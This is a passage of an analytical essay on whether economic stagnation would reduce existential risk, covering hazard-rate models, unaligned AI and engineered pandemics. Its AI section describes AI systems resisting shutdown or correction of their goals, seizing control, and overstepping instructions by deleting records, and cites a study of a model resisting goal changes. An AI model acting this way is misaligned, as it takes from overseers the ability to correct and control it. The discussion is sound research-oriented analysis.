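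If γ is exactly 1, a 1% sacrifice lowers welfare by the same amount at any level of wealth. V then grows only linearly, so the hazard rate falls like 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, and so on. The sum of these terms grows without limit, so catastrophe is eventually certain.

If γ is below 1, the pain of giving up 1% of income grows as fast as the value of the future, so the planner stops reducing the hazard rate while it is still above zero. Humanity can therefore survive indefinitely in this model only if γ is above 1, meaning that people become satisfied quickly enough that losing a fixed percentage of their income matters less and less as they get richer.

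Trammell and Aschenbrenner set γ to 1.5, a central estimate in macroeconomics. Changing it to 0.5 and leaving their other parameters alone reverses their result, making growth more dangerous than stagnation. The growing world's hazard rate would settle at about 0.5% a year, so it would last 200 years on average before a catastrophe, compared with 1,000 years for a world that stagnated at today's rate of 0.1%. Economists estimate γ from choices people make at incomes seen so far, and nobody has observed how people behave when they are fifty times richer.

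Indefinite survival also requires fast enough growth. If the level of technology rises in proportion to some power of time, it keeps improving forever but at a declining percentage rate. With Trammell and Aschenbrenner's parameters, that power has to be greater than 5, so linear growth would not be enough.

Expected growth also makes the future more valuable, which gives the planner a reason to spend more on safety now. People who learned that growth had ended for good would have less reason to make sacrifices for the future.

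### The simulation, and the same world frozen

Trammell and Aschenbrenner start their simulation in 1949, when nuclear war between superpowers became possible, so the present is about year 75. They set technology growth at 2% a year, α at 1 and β at 2, and choose the starting level of A so that a year of life today is worth four times a person's annual consumption, roughly in line with published estimates.

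In the model, the hazard rate today is about 0.1% a year. It rises until about year 100, when the planner starts paying for safety, and then declines. From today onwards, humanity has about a 65% chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether. A sudden ten-year leap in technology would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

A ten-year halt today would do roughly the reverse. Ten more years at an annual risk of 0.1% would add 0.01 to cumulative risk and lower the chance of long-run survival by about two-thirds of a percentage point. This is the newer model's estimate of the harm from short stagnation that Aschenbrenner warned about in his original draft. Someone who expects the future to contain trillions of lives may well consider it substantial. For the next few decades, though, the halt would reduce risk in this simulation, because the hazard rate would otherwise have been rising.

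Now suppose the halt is permanent. A 65% chance of survival corresponds to a cumulative risk of about 0.43. At a constant 0.1% a year, the frozen world reaches that total after

0.43 ÷ 0.001 = about 430 years

By then the stagnant world has faced as much risk as the growing world ever will, and it still has more ahead. This is arithmetic on parameters that Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose for illustration, not a forecast.

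A rough calculation from the model's formulas suggests that the frozen world's accumulated risk stays below the growing world's for a little under 300 years. In the growing world, the hazard rate peaks at a little under 0.2% a year and then takes roughly a century to return to today's level. Getting through the "time of perils" would take centuries, and more than nine-tenths of the growing world's remaining risk comes after the peak.

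The starting hazard rate is another weak point. When Trammell discussed Rice's question on the forum, he used 1% per century as his example, about a tenth of the rate in the simulation. At that rate, the frozen world would take 4,300 years to accumulate a risk of 0.43, although a lower starting rate would also make the growing world safer.

The simulation also leaves out any danger from invention itself. In his example, Trammell guessed that a halt would reduce the hazard rate by about a fifth. A similar reduction here would extend the 430 years to about 540.

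### Whether people would buy it

The planner in the model acts for the whole world. In a criticism copied into the thread under leopold's post, Carl Shulman said that this assumed away nearly all of the problem. He noted that real governments have rivals to fear, however rich they are. A single planner weighing consumption against danger would never have built nuclear arsenals for use in a war, because it would have had nobody to fight. It would also have prepared properly for pandemics after SARS.

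One reply is that impatience reduces spending on safety more than national selfishness does. The United States might pay ten times as much to prevent a global catastrophe if it cared about foreigners as much as about its own citizens, but many thousands of times as much if it cared about future centuries as much as about the present one. Aschenbrenner's model already allows for impatience, so on this view it accounts for most of the underspending.

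Thorstad's calculation in *High risk, low reward* supports part of this reply. If a country with 5% of the world's population joined a single world government, that government would serve twenty times as many people as the country's own. The two most populous countries each have more than 15%, so for them the multiple would be less than seven.

This doesn't fully answer Shulman, because a country in an arms race spends money on increasing the danger, rather than just spending too little on safety as a country that ignores foreigners does. Patience can even make a race worse, since rivals who care about the distant future have more reason to want control of it. Shulman pointed out that during the American nuclear monopoly, some scientists advocated a preventive war because they feared totalitarianism in the long run.

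*Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races*, a draft by Currie (2026), gives some support to the view that wealth buys safety. In one of its models, racing increases consumption, and the competitors stop racing once they are rich enough. Before then, they often take more risk than they should, so even in this favourable case wealth helps only late in the race.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that their stronger conclusions depend on good policy. They write that slowing technology could reduce cumulative risk if there were a policy failure "severe and lasting enough" to outweigh the benefits of growth. Their simulation gives some idea of how severe and lasting the failure would have to be. If the world starts paying for safety fifty years later than the planner would, and then does everything right, its chance of survival drops by four or five percentage points, and growth is still safer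 than a permanent freeze. If it never starts, the hazard rate keeps rising at 2% a year, and the chance of survival falls to 65% after about 113 years and to 50% after about 135. The frozen world takes about 430 and 690 years to reach the same levels.

So far, the world does not look much like the planner's. Ord estimated that, as of 2020, people spent about $100 million a year specifically on reducing existential risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this probably greatly understates the relevant effort, because regulation also costs money and many safety measures serve several purposes. But they also report an estimate by Shulman and the philosopher Elliott Thornley that $400 billion of well-chosen spending over a decade, or 0.06% of the world's consumption, could lower the chance of catastrophe in that decade from 1.85% to 1.75% or less, a cut of about 5%. If the estimate is even roughly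 right, governments are forgoing good-value safety spending that they could already afford.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), by Jakub Growiec and a co-author, similarly concludes that current efforts on AI safety are too small for the risk. Poverty is an unlikely explanation, because the countries building the most advanced AI are the richest in history.

2PM, a business commentary that favours speed, draws on Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model when it writes that growth "builds its own seatbelts". In the model, safety comes from heavy regulation and large sacrifices of consumption, and growth helps mainly by bringing these sooner. Trammell and Aschenbrenner state that the model gives no argument against regulating risky technology. An accelerationist who opposed the regulation would give up most of the safety that growth was supposed to provide.

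### Whether there is safety to buy

Even if the world were willing to pay for safety, the money might not help much. Thorstad calls the Kuznets argument one of the best arguments for believing in a time of perils, but he doubts that it works for the dangers people worry about most. People usually think existential risk is high because new technology is so destructive. Since future technology will be more powerful, the same reasoning suggests that future risk will be higher, and anyone who expects it to fall needs to explain why.

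In Aschenbrenner's 2020 model, a rich society moves workers and scientists from making consumer goods to improving safety. The model assumes that consumption drives the risk. That assumption fits climate change, where burning fuel does the damage, but it fits AI and engineered pathogens less well, since Thorstad thinks the danger there comes mainly from advances in technology.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that their newer model is robust to Thorstad's criticism of the earlier draft. They are right that it no longer treats consumption as the only source of danger, because better technology raises the hazard rate directly. But I think Thorstad's second objection still applies. He argues that more labour may not improve safety with existing technology, and that new safety technology can itself be dangerous. His example is asteroid defence. Stockpiling food helps a little, but real protection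 would require learning to deflect asteroids, and someone could use the same technology to steer one towards Earth. The newer model deals with this kind of difficulty by assuming that β is larger than α.

Much depends on that assumption. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that for a wide range of formulas, the hazard rate falls towards zero as long as consumption keeps growing without limit, but it may not fall fast enough for survival. If α and β both equal 1, risk is proportional to consumption, and better technology does not make a given standard of living safer. The chance of surviving forever is then zero, even with fast growth and perfect policy.

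They also consider a more optimistic formula, in which society protects each dangerous activity with several safeguards and a catastrophe happens only if all of them fail. If each safeguard fails half the time, three will all fail one time in eight, and ten about one time in a thousand. With the simulation's values for growth and γ, the hazard rate would eventually fall by 1% a year, compared with 0.4% in the main model. These figures assume that the safeguards fail independently. Ten safeguards give much less protection if a single bad assumption or government order can defeat them all.

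α and β also need not stay fixed. Safety measures might be weak now and very effective later, in which case past evidence would make the future look too dangerous. The reverse is equally possible. People can also become safer without becoming poorer by changing what they consume, for instance by replacing coal with solar power. How risk changes over time probably depends on which inventions arrive, in what order, and how well institutions hold up, and two exponents can't capture that. The claim that richer people have reason to spend a larger share of their income on survival is much better supported than the claim that their spending will be enough.

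Aschenbrenner's essay allows for a world so fragile that no amount of effort could prevent catastrophe, perhaps because weapons of mass destruction are too easy to build. He argued that people should act as if they live in one of the other worlds, since only those offer a very long future. On the forum, a commenter called Ben asked whether humanity might still last tens of millions of years in a world where catastrophe was ultimately unavoidable. Aschenbrenner replied that worlds where humanity survives for a very long time are dramatically more valuable, but that he wanted to think more about such cases. These cases matter a lot to anyone who cares about the next thousand years. If no amount of spending can make humanity safe, economic and technological stagnation at a low hazard rate may be the best way to gain time.

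### Paying for safety without growth

A stagnant world could still move resources from consumption to safety, but with the simulation's parameters, the planner would choose not to. At today's level of wealth and with no future growth, giving up the first 1% of consumption would buy safety worth only about 40% of its cost. Since neither wealth nor danger would change, the planner would make the same choice every year until the catastrophe.

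That result comes from setting β at 2. Trammell and Aschenbrenner calculate that Shulman and Thornley's estimate implies a value of at least 87 for small amounts of spending today. At 87, the first sacrifices would be worth more than ten times what they cost, even without growth. Trammell and Aschenbrenner caution that the estimate cannot establish whether the relationship holds for larger sums. If it did, giving up 1% of consumption would cut the hazard rate by nearly 60%. A better-governed frozen world, no richer than the world is now, would then take about 1,000 years to accumulate a risk of 0.43.

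A one-time shift of spending toward safety still leaves a constant hazard rate, so it delays catastrophe without preventing it. Safety research, by contrast, can keep lowering the rate. In Aschenbrenner's 2020 model, consumption and safety have separate technologies, so one can stop while the other advances. The newer model has a single level of technology, so freezing it also freezes vaccines and disease detection. Alex HT's case of zero growth with continuing safety work therefore fits the older model but not the newer one.

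The research would not have to be very successful. If it reduced the hazard rate by 0.23% a year, halving it about every 300 years, the frozen world's total risk would never exceed 0.43, giving it the same 65% chance of surviving forever as the growing world.

The table compares these possibilities, starting from 0.1% a year and using the simulation's β of 2.

| What happens from today | When the chance of survival falls to 65% |
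|---|---|
| Growth continues and nobody ever pays for safety | 113 years |
| Freeze, with nothing spent on safety | 430 years |
| Freeze, with 10% of consumption given up | 530 years |
| Freeze, with half of consumption given up | 1,720 years |
| Freeze, with research that halves the hazard rate in 100 years and then makes slower and slower progress | 7,300 years |
| Freeze, with research that lowers the hazard rate by 0.23% a year forever | Never, though it gets ever closer |
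| Growth continues and the planner pays for safety | Never, though it gets ever closer |
| Technology grows, consumption stays level and all the gains go into safety | Never; it stays above 95% |

In the fifth case, the hazard rate falls in proportion to 1 ÷ (1 + t/100), where t is the number of years since the freeze. Catastrophe is still certain eventually, but it is so far off that the certainty matters little in practice. This case may be the most realistic of the research cases, since a fixed number of researchers would probably find the easy improvements first.

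The last case is much the safest even though living standards stagnate, because technology keeps improving and people use all of the improvement to protect themselves. The model therefore supports growth in what humanity is able to do. Higher consumption helps only because people care more about safety as they get richer, and a society that already cared enough would not need it.

Extra safety effort would also help a growing world, so it is unfair to compare a careful stagnant world with a careless growing one. A commenter in the forum discussion *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* suggested raising the share of resources that goes to safety without changing growth, and thought that most people worried about existential risk were already trying to do this. Stagnation has an advantage over that policy only if safety work cannot keep up with new dangers, or if nobody can persuade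 the growing world to do that work.

It is also unclear how long useful safety research could continue if the rest of technology stood still. Better treaties, shelters and inspections need few new inventions, but a broad new class of vaccines needs advances in biology that could also help design pathogens, as Leigh noted of better modelling. Banning such work completely would end much of the research that the more hopeful rows of the table depend on, while allowing it would let dangerous technology keep advancing.

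## Unaligned AI: avoided or postponed

An AI system is unaligned if its goals conflict with what people want. A weak unaligned system is a nuisance, but one that people could no longer correct or switch off might kill everyone or take permanent control. Nobody has built a system that powerful, so unaligned AI is the standard example of an existential risk that depends on further invention. It is also the best argument for stagnation. Humanity would avoid the danger completely if invention stopped for good before anyone built such a system, but would only postpone it if invention later resumed.

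Rice relied on this when he tried to quantify his intuition in the comments on leopold's post. He took Ord's estimates for the next hundred years, removed unaligned AI and unforeseen risks, and reduced the figure for engineered pandemics. That lowered the chance of a human-caused catastrophe from about 19% to between 0.3% and 4%. He called the analysis naive because a halt to growth would change many other things.

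### From economic growth to AI takeover

Growth pays for chips, for the data centres that house them, and for the researchers who find better ways to train AI systems. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and his co-author Klaus Prettner use a simple formula for how much thinking software can do:

cognitive work done by software = A × ψ × computing power

Here A is the general level of technology and ψ (psi) is the efficiency of the algorithms. Human cognitive work depends on the number of people instead, and a company can double its chips much faster than a country can double its population. As long as some essential tasks need people, those tasks hold back the whole economy. Growiec and Prettner use the term "transformative AI" for systems that could do every economically valuable task better than people. With such systems, output could grow about as fast as computing power, which they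 estimate grows 20–30% a year.

They expect people to hand over important decisions at that point. A company or army that waits for people to decide will lose to one that doesn't, so even cautious people come under pressure to let the software decide. A system might also seize control, because almost any goal is easier to achieve if the system has more resources and can't be switched off. Even a system that isn't hostile could leave people without enough energy to live on if it controls the supply and has another use for it.

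Growiec and Prettner multiply the chances of these steps:

chance of AI catastrophe = p₁ × p₂ × [p₃ + (1 − p₃) × p₄]

The first term, p₁, is the chance that transformative AI arrives, and p₂ is the chance that it then takes over. The third, p₃, is the chance that its goals are wrong from the start. The fourth, p₄, is the chance that, if its goals seem right at first, people later discover a mistake and the system will not let them fix it. If all four are 50%, the chance of catastrophe is about 19%.

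A permanent freeze before transformative AI arrives makes p₁ zero, so the other three probabilities don't matter. It works by stopping progress in algorithms and general technology. Flat output alone would not be enough, because a country could still build more data centres by spending less on something else. A freeze that begins after transformative AI arrives is too late to change p₁, and it also stops people from developing better tools for checking the system.

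### A freeze in 2020 and a freeze in late 2026

When Rice removed AI from the list, Alex HT suggested that existing narrow AI might still be dangerous if people used it "in really bad ways". Rice asked how that could lead to an existential catastrophe. Alex HT had no specific scenario and conceded that the idea might just be implausible. That seems a fair conclusion about the AI systems of 2020.

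A freeze in late 2026 would preserve much more capable systems. In April 2026, Growiec and Prettner noted that some prominent people already thought AI had reached general human ability, although it had yet to transform the economy. They listed predicted arrival dates for transformative AI from 2027 to 2047, including a median forecast of 2032 on the prediction site Metaculus. If any of these dates is right, the freeze would still come in time, and Rice could still remove most of the AI risk, but with a much smaller safety margin. If transformative AI could plausibly arrive in 2027, most of the necessary inventions may already exist.

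Present AI systems can do serious harm without threatening extinction. Armies already use AI to identify targets and steer drones. A criminal might use an AI system to break into a hospital's computers, or a system working for an honest company might go beyond its instructions and delete records. These dangers would continue if technology stagnated, and could grow as more people used the same software. To cause an existential catastrophe by itself, though, a system would have to keep running while governments tried to shut it down, and either control what people need to survive or get hold of a weapon that could kill nearly all of them. A successful break-in is good evidence that a system can hack, but weak evidence that it could survive attempts to shut it down.

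Bad behaviour in present systems is more informative about p₃ and p₄, the chances that an AI has the wrong goals or resists correction. Growiec and Prettner expect AI systems to resist changes to their goals, since a system with new goals would stop pursuing the old ones. They cite a 2024 experiment in which Greenblatt and colleagues observed this behaviour in Anthropic's language model Claude. This is worrying for anyone planning to build stronger systems, but if none were ever built, the flaw would probably remain manageable and researchers could spend decades studying it.

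A freeze in late 2026 would therefore probably leave little AI risk compared with the risk it avoids, though more than the near-zero risk a freeze in 2020 would have left. Much of the remaining risk would come from people using AI to bring about other catastrophes, for instance to help design a pathogen or to keep a dictatorship in power forever.

### Better algorithms on existing chips

Suppose the freeze stops all progress in chips and the number of data centres stays the same, but programmers keep improving their algorithms. If efficiency doubled every year for ten years, the existing chips could do about 1,000 times as much computing work, which has the same effect in the formula as building 1,000 times as many chips. A country could reach transformative AI this way while its factories and living standards hardly changed.

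Better algorithms must therefore count as new dangerous technology if they give AI systems dangerous new abilities. The same goes for a much larger training run with an old algorithm, because in Gan's model, training any stronger system carries a risk. A freeze that allowed either would not be what Rice meant.

The assumption that no new dangerous technology appears is especially demanding for AI, because the equipment for inventing it would already be everywhere. Someone might connect a model from 2026 to ordinary software and find that it can do things its developers never noticed. The model would be unchanged, but people would know how to do something they couldn't do before, so it is unclear whether this would count as new technology. A strict freeze would have to forbid even this kind of experiment, along with any research that existing AI systems could do on their own successors. Enforcing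 that would probably require monitoring what people do on their computers.

### How much AI risk would be worth taking

In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) weighs the benefits of AI growth against the risk of extinction and asks when people should continue rapid AI progress and when they should stop. In the simpler model in the working-paper version, *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), people can run an advanced AI for as long as they like. While it runs, consumption grows by 10% a year, and each year brings a 1% chance that everyone dies. Switching it off ends both the growth and the danger, so stagnation in this model is perfectly safe.

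Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, or roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. Running the AI for another year costs 1% of that value, which is 6% of a year's consumption, and it raises consumption by 10%. So at first the gamble is worthwhile. As people get richer, life becomes more valuable compared with consumption, and they should stop when a year of life is worth

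growth rate ÷ annual risk = 10% ÷ 1% = 10 years of consumption

How long people should run the AI depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, they should run it for 40 years. They would end up 55 times richer if they survived, but they would have a one-in-three chance of dying out first. If γ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, having become 57% richer at a 4% risk of extinction. If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, they should never switch the AI on, at either value of γ.

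The only decision in Jones's second model is whether to use AI. Without it, consumption grows by 2% a year forever. With it, growth is much faster, but there is an immediate risk that everyone dies. The table gives the largest risk worth taking.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, and the death rate halves | Infinite consumption at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
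| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

When γ is 2 or 3, consumption can improve a person's life only up to a limit, so even infinite wealth adds little. Longer lives have no such limit, and Jones finds that if AI could double life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, accepting an existential risk of more than one in four could be reasonable. In a stagnant world, people would miss out on that medical progress as well as the extra consumption.

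Jones's planner treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. He acknowledges that many people would disagree, and anyone who thinks extinction is worse should accept less risk than the table suggests.

Growiec and Prettner reach much stricter limits. They compare ordinary growth of 1.75% a year with AI growth of 30%, set γ at 1.5, and discount the future at 3% a year. Their planner would accept an immediate extinction risk only if it were below 0.28%. If AI were certain to kill everyone eventually, the planner would go ahead with it only if extinction were at least 196 years away. If the danger kept rising as people consumed more, the planner would never go ahead.

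Most of the gap between these results and Jones's comes from the value they place on a year of life. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption in multiples of the minimum needed to survive. Working backwards from their results suggests that they set today's consumption at about 47,000 times that minimum, which looks more like annual consumption in dollars. With γ at 1.5, this makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with six for Jones. Using Jones's value with their other assumptions raises the acceptable risk from 0.28% to about 16%. Their conclusion that transformative AI must be almost completely safe therefore depends heavily on a very high value of life.

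### If the world without AI is dangerous too

Both papers assume in their main calculations that a world without advanced AI has no existential risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner object to this kind of assumption and call the supposed trade-off between growth and survival "typically illusory".

Growiec and Prettner reply that a constant background risk from other dangers has the same effect as discounting the future a little more, and that their results still hold as long as AI doesn't change that risk. They also think the background risk is small. Humanity would probably survive natural dangers alone for at least a few hundred thousand years, and they guess that nuclear and biological weapons reduce this by a factor of ten or a hundred. This implies a risk of roughly 0.003% to 0.03% a year.

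But the background risk matters much more if a successful AI would remove it, for example by designing vaccines and preventing nuclear war. The next table applies Growiec and Prettner's model to a world with no growth. It gives the largest immediate AI risk that their planner would accept, assuming that a well-aligned AI would end all other existential risk at once.

| Background risk in the frozen world | Future discounted at 3% a year | Future discounted at 0.2% a year |
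|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| 0.01% a year | 0.7% | 5% |
| 0.1% a year | 3.6% | 34% |

The bottom row uses the hazard rate from Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation. With that rate and a low discount rate, the planner would accept a one-in-three chance of immediate extinction to escape the frozen world. People who care about the distant future have the most to lose both from a bad AI and from a danger that never goes away.

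These figures rest on assumptions that favor AI. Growiec and Prettner point out that AI might increase the background risk by helping people design pathogens or by making nuclear escalation easier. A stagnant world might also reduce its risks through its own safety work. Still, assuming that stagnation is perfectly safe can make the acceptable AI risk seem many times lower than it is.

Growth without AI is another way out of stagnation, and it weakens the case for taking risks with AI. Houlden's forum post extending *The AI Dilemma* adds 2% annual growth to Jones's simpler model for the years when the AI is off. In one case, this reduces the optimal time to run the AI from 37 years to 15. So people in a stagnant economy have more reason to take risks with AI than people who are getting richer anyway, and a long stagnation could create pressure to end it in a dangerous way.

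### If growth resumes

A temporary freeze changes the date but not p₁, so any lasting benefit has to come from reducing the chance of a takeover, of wrong goals, or of a system that resists correction. In the example where every probability is 50%, the total is about 19%. Reducing the chance of wrong goals to 40% lowers the total to 17.5%, and also reducing the chance that the system resists correction to 40% lowers it to 16%. Halving the chance of a takeover would help more, because it would halve the total.

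The best-known argument that delay would help comes from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013), in *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* "FAI" is short for friendly AI, which most people now call aligned AI. Yudkowsky thought that building it would take a long series of insights, each depending on the one before, so adding researchers would not speed it up much. Unsafe AI seemed easier to put together from separate pieces, with a lot of computing power to make up for poor understanding. Faster growth provides more researchers and computers, so it would help unsafe AI more. He would have preferred a world where unsafe AI was due in 2055 rather than 2035.

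He was right about the importance of computing power, since the leading systems of 2026 come from enormous training runs. It is less clear that safety research has to be slow and sequential. According to Growiec and Prettner, the industry's main plan is to have each generation of AI researchers help supervise and train the next. If that works, safety research can also use more computers, and it would benefit from capable AI systems, which a very early freeze would prevent.

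In the comments on Yudkowsky's post, Wei Dai made a simpler argument that safe AI is harder to build and gets less effort. He supposed that unsafe AI takes 1,000 units of work and safe AI takes 2,000, while people do 10 units a year on unsafe AI and 1 on safe AI. With no economic growth, unsafe AI arrives in 100 years. If growth raises both kinds of work by 5% a year, it arrives in about 35. AI research continues at a constant rate without growth in his example, so ordinary economic stagnation postpones unsafe AI but doesn't prevent it.

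In both the stagnant and the growing world, people have done only 100 of the 2,000 units of safety work when unsafe AI arrives. But Dai argued that a longer wait leaves more time for something to change. Suppose concern about AI adds 5 percentage points to the annual growth of safety work, whatever the economy does. In the stagnant world, safety work would then grow by 5% a year, and researchers would finish the 2,000 units after about 92 years, just in time. In the growing world, it would grow by about 10% a year, but they would have done only about 350 units when unsafe AI arrived. Delay helps a great deal in this example because support for safety grows independently of the economy. If stagnation also stopped that support from growing, the advantage would disappear.

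Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, thought Yudkowsky's argument required too many things to be true at once, including that AI would determine the whole future, arrive soon, and depend on one particular kind of theory. He put the chance that all of them were true below 1% and expected growth to matter far more through its effect on war. Yudkowsky replied that people can make almost anything, even a moon landing, look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps. Christiano answered that this did not make a detailed prediction any more likely to be right.

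Christiano's objection was strong against the idea that slightly slower growth in 2013 would noticeably improve the future. But he also noted that growth affects AI work more directly the closer it is in time to that work, so by 2026 the direct effect is much harder to dismiss as trivial. A complete halt is also a bigger change than one percentage point of growth, and its effect does not depend on Yudkowsky's theory about which research is easier to divide up.

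The effect on AI risk also depends on what causes the slowdown. A commenter, Kawoomba, noted that a cold war between the United States and China could reduce economic growth while greatly speeding up military research, and Yudkowsky agreed. That kind of stagnation would bring dangerous AI sooner, and the people building it would be in a hurry.

One argument against delay is that growth would make people rich enough to pay for safety, but this may happen too late for AI. In leopold's thread, Alex HT accepted that if AI arrives within 50 to 100 years, the long-term safety benefits of growth never come. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's planner starts paying for safety about 25 years from now, long after the Metaculus median of 2032. More wealth could still help before then if people spent it on AI safety, but Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that only about $50 million went to reducing catastrophic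 AI risks in 2020, compared with billions for making AI more capable.

Stagnation might only delay advanced AI, leaving the same chance of disaster after people have faced other dangers in the meantime. If those dangers carry a risk of 0.1% a year, a ten-year freeze adds about 1% to cumulative risk. In the example with a 19% AI risk, the freeze would have to reduce that risk by about 0.8 percentage points to break even. Lowering the chance of wrong goals from 50% to 40% would do slightly better. A decade of serious safety research might well achieve this, but a decade of recession in which laboratories cut their safety teams would not.

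### Stopping AI while the economy grows

Many of the arguments for delay support stopping or slowing only AI. General stagnation would also stop progress in medicine, clean energy and the research that might make AI safe. Differential technological development means speeding up protective technologies while holding back dangerous ones. Trammell and Aschenbrenner, whose main results are about speeding up all technologies together, accept that this selective approach can work better than changing the overall pace. They give the example of supporting vaccines and discouraging technologies that make it easier to engineer pathogens.

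The same approach can apply within AI research. In the discussion of Yudkowsky's post, Dai favoured work on giving an AI the right goals over work on keeping its goals stable while it improves itself, partly because the first would be less useful to someone building an unsafe AI. A general freeze would hold back both kinds of work.

Stopping AI alone has a drawback that a general freeze avoids. If developers stop training stronger systems but the stock of computing power keeps growing at 20–30% a year, it will be 6 to 14 times as large after ten years, a build-up that AI researchers call a hardware overhang. When the halt ends, developers could use all of it at once and leap to a much stronger system. In a general freeze, computing power would stop growing too, so development would restart from where it stopped. A selective halt could get the same protection by also limiting the number of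 chips, or by making developers scale up their training runs gradually afterwards.

Houlden estimates the effects of a six-month AI pause during which the rest of the economy grows by 2% a year. He assumes that AI would otherwise bring 30% growth and a 1% annual risk of extinction, and that safety research during the pause cuts this risk to 0.95% or 0.9%. The pause improves welfare only if extra consumption loses its value slowly and either the discount rate is low or the risk falls to 0.9%. The largest gain is about 3% of the value of the future. In the other cases, the pause does slight harm because people wait longer for the benefits of AI.

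That calculation counts delayed consumption as a loss, so it can favor not pausing even when a pause would make extinction less likely. It also implies that people will choose to run the AI for longer after a pause because it is safer, which offsets some of the safety gained. Anyone who wants a pause to reduce existential risk would therefore also need to limit the AI's use afterwards.

If extra time helps only when safety research produces protection, as in Gan's model, it makes sense to make each new step in AI development conditional on evidence that the safety work has succeeded. A delay until a fixed date could end before the research has produced that protection.

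Competition is the main obstacle to any such plan. Growiec and Prettner doubt that rival developers can credibly promise to slow down, and add that an agreement within the United States would still fail if China and others did not join. A worldwide economic stagnation would at least affect every country, but would not make them trust each other. If they were still rivals when it ended, each would have the same reason as before to build the more powerful system first.

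## Engineered pandemics: a risk that a freeze would only partly remove

An engineered pandemic is an outbreak of a disease that people have made more dangerous, whether they release it on purpose or by accident. Unlike an AI takeover, it doesn't depend entirely on future inventions. Biologists can already alter viruses, and their knowledge and equipment would keep reaching new people after research stopped. But making a pathogen that could kill nearly everyone may require new discoveries, which a freeze would prevent.

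For deliberate attacks, a rough formula separates the parts of the problem:

annual risk = people able to attack × chance that each tries in a year × chance that an attempt ends in existential catastrophe

The last term depends on the worst pathogen those people can make and on how good the world's defences are. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 10,000 people have the ability, one in a million of them tries each year, and one attempt in a hundred ends in catastrophe. The risk is then 0.01% a year. A freeze gives only partial protection because the number of capable people can grow without any new discoveries. If it reaches 100,000 while the pathogens and defences stay the same, the risk rises to 0.1% a year.

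### The worst pathogen

A freeze helps most with the first part of the problem, because it stops the worst pathogen that people could make from getting worse. Mirror life is the clearest example. The molecules in living things have a handedness, like gloves, and a mirror bacterium would be built from their mirror images. In December 2024, Adamala and 37 other scientists warned in *Confronting risks of mirror life* that the immune systems of people, animals and plants might fail to recognise such a bacterium, and that it might spread widely because few natural enemies could attack it. Nobody has made one, and the group thought that doing so was at least a decade away and would take large investments and major technical advances.

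A freeze in 2026 would therefore almost certainly prevent mirror bacteria for as long as it lasted. But this is only a modest argument for general stagnation. Making a mirror organism is a fairly well-defined project that no industry depends on, so governments could ban it and let the rest of biology continue.

### The people able to make it, and the people who want to

Terrorists have found biological weapons hard to make. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo recruited trained scientists in the 1990s and still failed. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argued in a 2014 book that the main obstacle has been difficult laboratory work, and that access to materials has been a smaller problem. The economist Matt Clancy uses her argument in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (2024), which analyzes whether faster science is worth the danger.

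A freeze wouldn't stop people from learning these skills. Universities would still train biologists, and experienced staff would still move between laboratories. Clancy estimates that a new technology takes about 54 years to spread from the leading countries to the average person in the world. At that pace, the biology of the 2020s would still be spreading in the 2070s. The estimate is based on incomes and life expectancy, so it is a poor guide to how fast a dangerous skill spreads. A terrorist group could acquire one long before the average person did. Secrecy would help only briefly. The mathematician John von Neumann, whom Clancy quotes, thought in 1955 that military science could be kept secret for perhaps five years.

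AI might speed this up by tutoring people. The best test so far is a randomised trial by Hong and colleagues (February 2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience a series of practical tasks. Half could use only the internet, and the others could also use AI models from mid-2025. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the internet group completed the core tasks, a difference that was not statistically significant. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. Pooling the results suggested that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the margin of error included no benefit.

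This is somewhat reassuring about beginners in 2025, but only about nine people completed the core tasks, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect. It is also weak evidence about trained scientists, who may be better at using an AI model's advice and spotting its mistakes.

The AI companies had already become more cautious. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stricter safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model would meaningfully help people with basic technical training develop biological weapons. Two months later, OpenAI rated its ChatGPT agent "high" for biological capability, also as a precaution. Neither company claimed to have shown that a novice could succeed. But a freeze in late 2026 would leave stronger models than these in use, and people would have decades to learn to use them more effectively. Clancy thinks it will probably be impossible to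 stop people from using open versions without safeguards.

The number of people able to engineer a pandemic would not grow forever in a frozen world, because a flat economy can support only so many laboratories. The number might level off quite early if governments did a good job of licensing equipment or checking the customers of companies that make DNA.

A freeze would not directly change how many people want to cause a pandemic. Attempts seem to be rare. Clancy describes a 2014 report for which futurists and biosecurity experts forecast biological attacks by various groups between 2013 and 2022. Their middle estimates added up to 2.75 attacks, and apparently only one happened. A long stagnation might make more people angry enough to try, but the greater worry is probably that some of the few who already want to will gain the skills. Pandemics can also start by accident, and a freeze would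 make accidents less likely to the extent that it ended the riskiest experiments.

### Defences that stop improving

Fast progress can favour the defence because governments and large companies usually get new technology before small groups do. Clancy argues, in a passage quoted under his forum post *Report on the Desirability of Science Given New Biotech Risks*, that slower science makes the world less safe by "leveling the playing field" between large and small organisations. If terrorists are always ten years behind the best government laboratories, then while science advances quickly, the laboratories have ten years of discoveries that the terrorists lack. After a ten-year freeze, the terrorists would have caught up.

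This argument is good but incomplete, because an attacker needs only one pathogen that works, and a government can be ten years ahead of the attacker and still have no defense against it.

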